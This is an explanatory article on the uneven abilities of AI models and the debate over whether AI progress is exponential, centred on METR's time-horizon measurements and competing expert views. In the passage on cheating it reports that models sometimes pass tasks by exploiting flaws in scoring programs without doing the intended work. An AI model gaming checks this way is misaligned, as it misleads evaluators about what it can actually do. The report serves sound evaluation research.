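# Multi-dimensional intelligence and the dispute over exponential AI progress

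## Uneven abilities and what exponential growth means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at different speeds in different abilities. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can advance from school exercises to research mathematics within two or three years and still be worse than a ten-year-old at reading an analog clock. The same system can therefore be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. This unevenness makes it hard to say whether AI progress is exponential. Experts disagree, and much of their disagreement comes from looking at different abilities or measuring the same ability differently.

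### Medals, errands and clocks

The best-known example of these uneven abilities contrasts success in a mathematics contest with failure on a question about an errand. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's top school students. Google's system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The year before, Google had scored 28 points and earned silver, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Some months after the 2025 olympiad, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to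 walk, according to an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express.

A joke variant with a car wash in place of the repair shop spread over social media in February 2026 and has since been studied a great deal. That month, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put it to 53 models ten times each for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Five models chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. Retellings tend to omit that he also gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options. Only 71.5% of them chose "drive", though most of the models did worse.

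Some current models still fail. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the answer "drive" proves little, because a model that always favours the cautious option will get it right without taking the car into account. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in pairs that differ by a word or two. For example, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp, which reverses the sensible choice. A model's score is how often it picks the demanding action when the hidden condition holds, minus how often it picks that action when the condition is absent. Among model versions from July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, slightly above the human raters' 0.867, and the other nine models scored below the raters. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios went into the test. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition that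 applied, but it acted as if a condition held in 18% of the cases where it didn't. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of samples on scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination.

Models score lower on a harsher test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions with an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, surrounded by figures that prompt calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. These are not everyday error rates, since the researchers kept questions because a strong model had failed on them. When the researchers removed the distracting task from cases in which a model had recognised the trap and complied anyway, the model could often supply the relevant common sense. The models seem to have trouble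 applying knowledge when distracted, which may be different from lacking common sense.

None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the leading models of autumn 2026. Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, has one answer from each of four models, which is too few to support a conclusion. GPT-5.5's answer was to walk, and the other three were to drive. A pass on the original question would not settle much now, because the question has been famous since February and models may have learned the answer from their training text, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise themselves.

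Analog clocks are a cleaner example because reading them involves no trick. ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar, has 720 questions on 180 clock designs. Stanford HAI reports that people read 90.1% of the correctly drawn clocks right, while GPT-5.4, the top model in March 2026, managed 50.6% and the weakest of the fifteen models in its chart 8.9%. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Arithmetic does not seem to be the problem, since The Decoder noted that in an earlier round of the same test, models that read the time correctly almost always got the follow-up calculations right. Stanford HAI also describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained models further on 5,000 synthetic clock pictures. The models improved on familiar styles but failed on real photographs and distorted dials.

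This weakness is shrinking, however. In a smaller 2025 test, the best of seven models read 22.6% of the clocks correctly, though its clocks were different, so the results are not strictly comparable. The March 2026 figure already predates several model releases. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a paper on drawing clocks by computer, uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the drawings. This suggests that their readings are at least somewhat reliable, but it is only indirect evidence.

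*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gives more recent results for a related skill, recognising which way the symbols on an eye chart point. GPT got 97.0% right in its fast mode and Gemini 43.0%. Grok went from 64.1% to 96.6% when it had time to reason. A claim like "AI cannot judge directions" is therefore true of one product in one setting and false of another. A single measurement can show that a system is behind on some ability, but it takes at least two to show whether the system is improving.

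The most recent example of uneven abilities involves a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and says the model helped solve long-standing open problems. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests whether models can investigate a client's records and produce reliable tax work, GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8% of attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8%. Both results come from companies with commercial interests. The tax test also has a very high pass mark, 95% of the points on a marking scheme, and there is no score for human accountants, so we can't tell whether 4.8% is below the human level.

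### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

The observation that machines have uneven abilities is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes a computer comparatively little computation, while the low-level perception that every toddler manages takes a great deal. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and it still describes household robots rather well. Stanford HAI reports that they succeed at 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% in a software simulation of robot manipulation. The paradox describes driverless cars less well. Waymo's cars reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, although driverless services so far run mostly in favourable weather and with people on call off-site.

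The word "jagged" came later, when Dell'Acqua and co-authors wrote in 2023 of a "jagged frontier" between the office tasks that AI can do and those it cannot. As *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, this frontier does not follow how difficult people think the tasks are. A worker therefore cannot guess from a task's apparent difficulty whether to give it to AI. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence". He wrote in 2024 that some things work extremely well by human standards while others "fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with the human brain, where he said many abilities are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

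People's abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over many people. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define jaggedness relative to the typical human pattern. A model with the same relative strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, whatever its overall level, and a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from the human one.

*DynaPix* (2026) is a small example in which the order of difficulty was reversed between people and models. Test-takers see possible future states of a simulated scene and choose the right one, either after a stated length of time or at a certain event. People did best on the elapsed-time questions, with 83.3% correct, while the best model got 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the event questions, people did no better than the models. The human results come from three annotators and 59 questions, so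 the exact percentages deserve less weight than the reversal.

Such comparisons call for a capability profile: a system's level on each of several abilities, usually relative to people. Morris and colleagues work out a minimal one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a mathematics competition the model stood 1.99 standard deviations above the average of the human comparison group, and on a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, it stood 1.02 below. (They also compress whole profiles into one number, a jaggedness index.)

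### Benchmarks, ceilings and doubling times

The levels in a profile usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks report a percentage, which makes exponential growth hard to measure because percentages stop at 100. For example, Stanford HAI reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% within a single year. The score grew at least 3.8-fold, and it cannot grow that much again on the same exam because it would have to exceed 100%.

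Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated because of that 98% score. Scores on a saturated benchmark level off even if the systems are still improving, because the test has little room left to show further gains.

Exponential growth has an exact meaning that everyday speech has worn away. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, the doubling time, is then constant. If a quantity starts at x₀ and its doubling time is d, its value after time t is

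x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d).

Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double. A test score can also rise sharply within months without growing exponentially.

Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. The steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 are therefore all the same length. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking.

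### One system, four observers

Suppose a hypothetical system has two abilities. Ability A is the length of task it can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This resembles the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. A starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4 months, and the human level is 8 hours. Ability B is the success rate on a different kind of task. It stays at 20%, while people succeed 90% of the time.

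| | Start | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| Ability B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A relative to people | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| B relative to people | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of the two relative levels | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| Lower of the two relative levels | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Two years contain six doublings, so A ends at 2 × 2⁶ = 128 hours. An observer who follows A reports 64-fold growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while an observer who follows B reports no progress.

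Another observer combines the two levels into one figure for the whole system by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This is a reasonable choice, since the growth it shows does not depend on whether A is measured in hours or minutes. The mean grows by a factor of √(64 × 1) = 8, so it doubles every 8 months. It passes the human level during month 17, when the system still fails four times out of five on B. The last observer thinks a system is only as capable as its weakest part, and so tracks the lower of the two levels relative to people. That line is flat and identical to the line for B, but this observer uses it to describe the whole system.

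All four have the same data and have calculated correctly. They disagree about what to measure, so more careful measurement would not settle the matter. The real dispute is also about what will happen to B next, which the example leaves out.

One position is that AI progress is exponential and that the same growth will eventually reach the abilities that are now weak. A second is that progress is rapid only in certain kinds of task, especially those where a computer can check the result quickly and automatically, so growth in those tasks is no guide to progress in others. A third is that the question of whether intelligence is growing exponentially has no answer, because different abilities share no common scale and any average of them depends on what someone chose to include.

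## The view that AI progress is exponential and its weak points are temporary

People who hold that AI progress is exponential usually cite one chart first. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates how long a software task each new model can complete and plots the result against the model's release date. The points have stayed near a straight line on a logarithmic axis since 2019. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's work "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nathan Witkin quotes and attacks that praise in *Against the METR graph*.

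The chart covers only programming and research tasks with clear pass-or-fail results. Anyone who concludes from it that AI in general is improving exponentially, and that the weak abilities will catch up, must also show that whatever causes the trend also improves other abilities.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks that take people very different amounts of time. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the examples of answering a question about programming syntax, which takes a person seconds, and repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, which takes about 30 hours.

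Skilled people then do the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it act on a computer, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. In the version that METR (2026) set out in a post that March, the probability p of success on a task that takes people a time t is

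p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and fails most probable, with less weight on each task that has many near-duplicates in the suite. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

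As an example, suppose an older and a newer model each make 100 attempts at four invented tasks.

| Human time | Passes, older model | Passes, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 94 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 80 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 50 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 20 |

The best fit for the older model has a 50% horizon, h, of one hour and a slope, β, of 1. The newer model has the same slope and an h of four hours. With this slope, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it is 15 minutes for the older model and one hour for the newer. If the newer model came out ten months later, both horizons doubled twice in that time, so the doubling time is five months. METR does the same with real models, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons to estimate the doubling time.

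A horizon of 12 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Many people misread it as meaning that the model works on its own for 12 hours, but the model usually finishes such tasks much faster than the person would.

### Seven months, then faster

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper, used 170 tasks and found that the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, models would be able to complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, since the trend could change and the tasks might not represent real work.

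In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows some of the results. The last row comes from March 2026, after METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures are probably somewhat too high.

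| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

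From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings in 35 months. The doubling time depends on where the count begins, and also on which tasks are in the suite:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
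| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, and one of 89 days by about 17. If both figures are right, the doubling time has shrunk and growth has been faster than exponential. But the acceleration is less certain than the growth. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no interval for the one since 2024. The new task suite also steepened the trend, because it lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

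*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an independent benchmark of machine-learning problems, finds that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a pace similar to METR's. It estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure. The estimates of task length differ much more than the estimates of growth rate, a pattern that recurs whenever someone re-examines METR's data.

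The suite soon became too easy, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. That spring Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, and METR said it could no longer measure such models accurately with its existing tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement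 than at coding.

### How much error the measure can bear

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. It is wide because a benchmark needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved a pre-correction estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote that METR is serious when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

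METR's staff think the trend has value despite the noise. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, does not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that forecast already looked much too conservative to her. This seems reasonable, because an error of a factor of two or three in one estimate cannot account for a 200-fold rise. Such an error can easily create or hide an acceleration over a few months, though, and Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up was real.

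More long tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest.

Even the measured times vary a lot. METR calculates that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR capped every task at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by only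 10–15%.

Witkin argues that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, helps to show how much this could matter. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

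If every human time is too long by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart is too high by the same distance, and the slope of the line does not change. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if stronger programmers did the harder tasks, though METR's public data cannot be used to test this. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short for a typical programmer, and the chart would understate the growth. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a deeper problem with the units. He finds that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

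The choice of curve can cause better results to lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitted curve can account for those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises its predicted success rate on very long tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

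Opus 4.6's result also depended heavily on a handful of public tasks, and without them its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these. METR suspects that the model is simply good at the optimisation problems among them and that a few tasks can change the result a lot. It considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics, and finds that most reasonable analyses give results within its published intervals.

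Cheating makes the choice of tasks and the scoring of attempts matter even more. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the intended work, and METR removed or changed some tasks in January because they were too easy to cheat on. In the invented example above, suppose the newer model got all 20 of its passes on the 16-hour task by cheating. If METR counted them as failures, the model's 50% horizon would drop from four hours to about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the doubling time would lengthen from five months to almost seven. The 80% horizon would hardly change, because it depends mainly on the shorter tasks.

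### The 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mainly objects that a graph that uses a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, which he argues has been the central problem of generative AI. He reasons that nobody would let an employee who fails half the time work unsupervised, and he wants to see results at 95% or 99%.

Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's old suite is 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Part of the gap comes from the shallow curve, which METR says depresses 80% horizons, but most of it is presumably real.

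METR responds by publishing both series, which grow at similar rates. Marcus accepts that the 80% version has the same general shape. Benjamin Todd (2026) adds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026, while most forecasters had expected this at the end of the year.

If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a fixed time. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about three and a half doublings. At the pace since 2023, the 80% horizon would therefore reach any given length about 15 months after the 50% horizon. A supporter of the exponential view can accept Marcus's point and reply that reliability will come later as the same trend continues.

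This reply works fairly well for an 80% success rate but much less well for 99%. In the invented example, the newer model's 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes, so it would need between six and seven more doublings to reach four hours. That assumes the curve holds at such high success rates, and the failures on trivial tasks are a reason to doubt it. People make mistakes on trivial tasks too, at a rate of between one in 200 and one in 100 according to research METR cites. But a suite of 228 tasks, in which some of the longest times are guesses, provides very little evidence about performance at 99%. The 50% horizon is a sensible way to compare models and may be informative about work that somebody checks afterwards, but an employer can't use it to work out how long a job a model can safely do alone.

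### From software tasks to AI in general

Marcus also points out that the graph covers only software development, and METR agrees that this is a limit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) says that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, and sets out to apply the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Anyone who uses the graph to draw a conclusion about AI in general therefore needs a reason to expect the same growth in other fields.

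Todd's reason is the causes of the growth. In March 2025 he named four:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text
- reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts
- test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on each problem
- agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it carry out many steps

He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and writes that they have so far. None is specific to programming. Better pretraining improves many abilities at once, and a model that can use tools and correct its own errors has an advantage in accounting or biology as well as in code.

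Marcus, by contrast, attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, programs that verify answers and other tools around the model. He does not think the advance shows that larger models will keep improving indefinitely. Todd's prediction depends little on which of the four drivers caused the advance, as long as at least some of them continue and help broadly. The prediction would be weaker if the tools helped mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer.

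Supporters can also explain why a weak ability may look as if it isn't improving. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour on tasks that take people 64 hours, and take β to be 1 again. The formula gives a success rate of 1.5%, which rises to 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33% and 50% with successive doublings of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the score on a test of these tasks would rise by fewer than ten points in the first year and by almost 40 in the second, although the horizon grows at the same rate throughout. An observer who sees a score of 3% and concludes that the ability is stuck may be looking at the early part of this curve. Todd says he made a mistake of this kind by not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

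The explanation works only if the ability is on such a curve. A score that stays at 3% through several generations of models would be evidence against it.

Past weaknesses give some support to the view that weak points are temporary, and mathematics is the best example. In One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Ethan Mollick writes that AI went from terrible to superhuman at mathematics in 30 months. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and was surprised by how fast models crossed it. Models' failures on errand questions and analog clocks also roughly fit the pattern.

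But Mollick reports in the same article that AI is still quite a bad long-form writer. Developers often overcome weaknesses once they concentrate on them, and those cases are easy to remember. These successes do not show that every weakness will be overcome, let alone as quickly as AI improved at mathematics.

Another argument for the exponential view is that AI now helps to build its successors. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's 11-week examination of internal data at Anthropic. As of October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If this continues, the doubling time could keep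 shrinking, and researchers would have more help improving whatever models still do badly.

The finding is important, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The twofold speed-up also applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project has nevertheless updated its forecasts in response to the report. He warns that small changes in an exponential's acceleration can dramatically change the predictions people extrapolate from it.

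OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses tasks from the work of its own research staff, which is closer to ordinary employment than METR's tasks are. It estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task at which they succeeded 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

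A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, far below the figure of about 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's trend badly overestimates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening at the 80% success threshold. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

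## The view that rapid progress is confined to certain kinds of task

People who think rapid progress is confined to certain kinds of task would expect OpenAI's agents to do much better at some kinds of research than at others. They accept that the curves for programming and mathematics are steep, but believe the causes of the growth are strong in a few fields and weak in most others. If so, the curves are poor evidence about intelligence in general.

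Four prominent people make versions of this argument, but they disagree about why AI's abilities are uneven and whether they will stay that way. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes the unevenness to companies training their models hardest where a program can check the results and where the ability is worth money. He sees no fundamental barrier to improvement elsewhere.

Marcus thinks the problem is the design of language models. R&D World reports that in a 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, he argued that different parts of the mind work in different ways, and that a language model does only one of the things a mind does, predicting sequences. He says such systems often have trouble outside the material they were trained on, a weakness he first described in 1998. He favours hybrid systems and specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins.

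Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to what the models learn from. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Read literally, that claim no longer applies to the leading models, which also learn from images and from practice on tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes it in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She agrees that bodies, drives and engagement with the world matter to intelligence. But her main argument is that a test score doesn't show the same thing in a machine as in a person, and she doesn't forecast where AI will stop.

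### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Karpathy's explanation depends on how reinforcement learning works. Developers have a model make many separate attempts at a problem, say in mathematics, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025), Karpathy gives an example in which three of a hundred attempts reach the right answer, and training reinforces every step in those three, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the only feedback from a long attempt is whether the answer was right.

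A method this wasteful needs a huge number of attempts. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy therefore names three conditions for a task a model can practise: the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. If a developer wants a hundred attempts at each of 10,000 problems, a program that checks each attempt in one second can finish the million checks on a single processor in under 12 days. An expert who needs ten minutes for each attempt would take about 80 working years. Judging a single attempt at a business strategy might take several years.

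Training data is also easier to produce when answers are easy to check. A model can generate many solutions, and developers can train on the ones that pass. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that such added data explained part of the growth in METR's chart. They argued that results might be quite different in fields where this data is harder to produce. Pass-or-fail tasks like METR's are the easiest for developers to train for.

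Karpathy adds that developers choose what to train. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, which he attributes to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI put into the training set. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign of general progress. Developers focus so heavily on code because it is valuable, and they may give other checkable tasks no attention.

In his review of 2025, which MarketNews reposted, Karpathy wrote that most of that year's progress came from training on checkable rewards, and that this training used computing power originally meant for pretraining. In an earlier post, he listed mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers among the fast-moving fields. He wrote that progress was slower in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

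But examples that fit the pattern are weaker evidence than they seem. Mathematics and code also have abundant training text, and code has a large market, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress is due to checking. The chess example involves added data and no reward. And once the explanation includes what companies care about, it can account for almost any slow-improving ability after the fact. A better test would be to train a model on a neglected but checkable task and see whether its performance improves as fast as it did on code.

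The explanation also gives no reason to expect the gaps to last. If writing or planning lags because nobody has built good training for it, the lag could end soon after someone does. Karpathy said in 2026 that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge an essay.

### A limited training budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, express mathematically the idea that training effort is limited and goes mostly to a few abilities. In their account, each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, in the direction that most reduces a measure of error. This improves some abilities a lot and others hardly at all.

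If g is the gradient of the error, which determines the direction of the step, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction that most improves ability i, the share of the step that goes to ability i is

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|.

The angle brackets measure how far the two directions line up. Adding up an ability's shares over all steps, with larger steps counting for more, gives the total training it received, Wᵢ. Shu and Wei define jaggedness, J, as the variance of the abilities' gains, and their central theorem is

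J ≥ α² · Var(W) − K.

Here α is the smallest gain a unit of training can produce, and K is an error term that shrinks as the steps get smaller. In words, if training is concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven too.

The theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly with the parameters and that no step makes any of the relevant abilities worse. It also assumes that the gain from a unit of training always lies between two limits, α and β. Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. Suppose training consists of two units, and the second is twice as effective as the first. Ability A receives all of the first unit and a quarter of the second, and ability B receives the rest. A gains 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and B gains 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. A received 1.25 units of training and B only 0.75, but they improved equally, which the theorem rules out if K is negligible. The result does hold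 if training is equally effective throughout.

According to a further theorem, more training for one ability leaves less for the others when the budget is fixed. This is partly true by definition, since the shares always add up to one, even when a step greatly improves every ability. More training for one ability lowers the minimum gain that the theorem guarantees for the others, but their actual gains may not fall, because training one ability can help another.

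Shu and Wei measure this help with a coupling coefficient, κ, the cosine of the angle between the directions that improve the two abilities. Suppose coding and planning respond equally strongly to training, and a step aimed only at coding raises the coding score by 10 points. If κ is 0.5, the planning score rises by 5 points. If κ is zero, it doesn't change, and if κ is −0.2, it falls by 2 points.

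Much of the dispute over exponential progress can be expressed in terms of κ. Todd argues that the causes of growth are general, which in these terms means that most abilities have a strong positive coupling with mathematics and code. Those who think progress is confined to certain kinds of task expect the coupling to be weak. Shu and Wei report no experiments and do not measure the coupling. They predict that a larger model trained on the same narrow goal will remain jagged, and that a neglected ability will recover if developers add a training goal for it. If the second prediction is right, weak abilities are weak because training has neglected them, not because models cannot acquire them.

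### Faculties that may be missing

Some sceptics argue that current models lack certain human faculties altogether, so more training of the same kind has nothing to improve. Memory is the usual example. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He described a model's knowledge from training as a "hazy recollection" stored in its parameters. The model can use the text of a conversation precisely, much as a person uses working memory, but loses it when a new session starts with an empty context. People seem to transfer some of the day's events into lasting memory during sleep, and he said language models had no equivalent. He guessed that solving this and the other problems would take about a decade.

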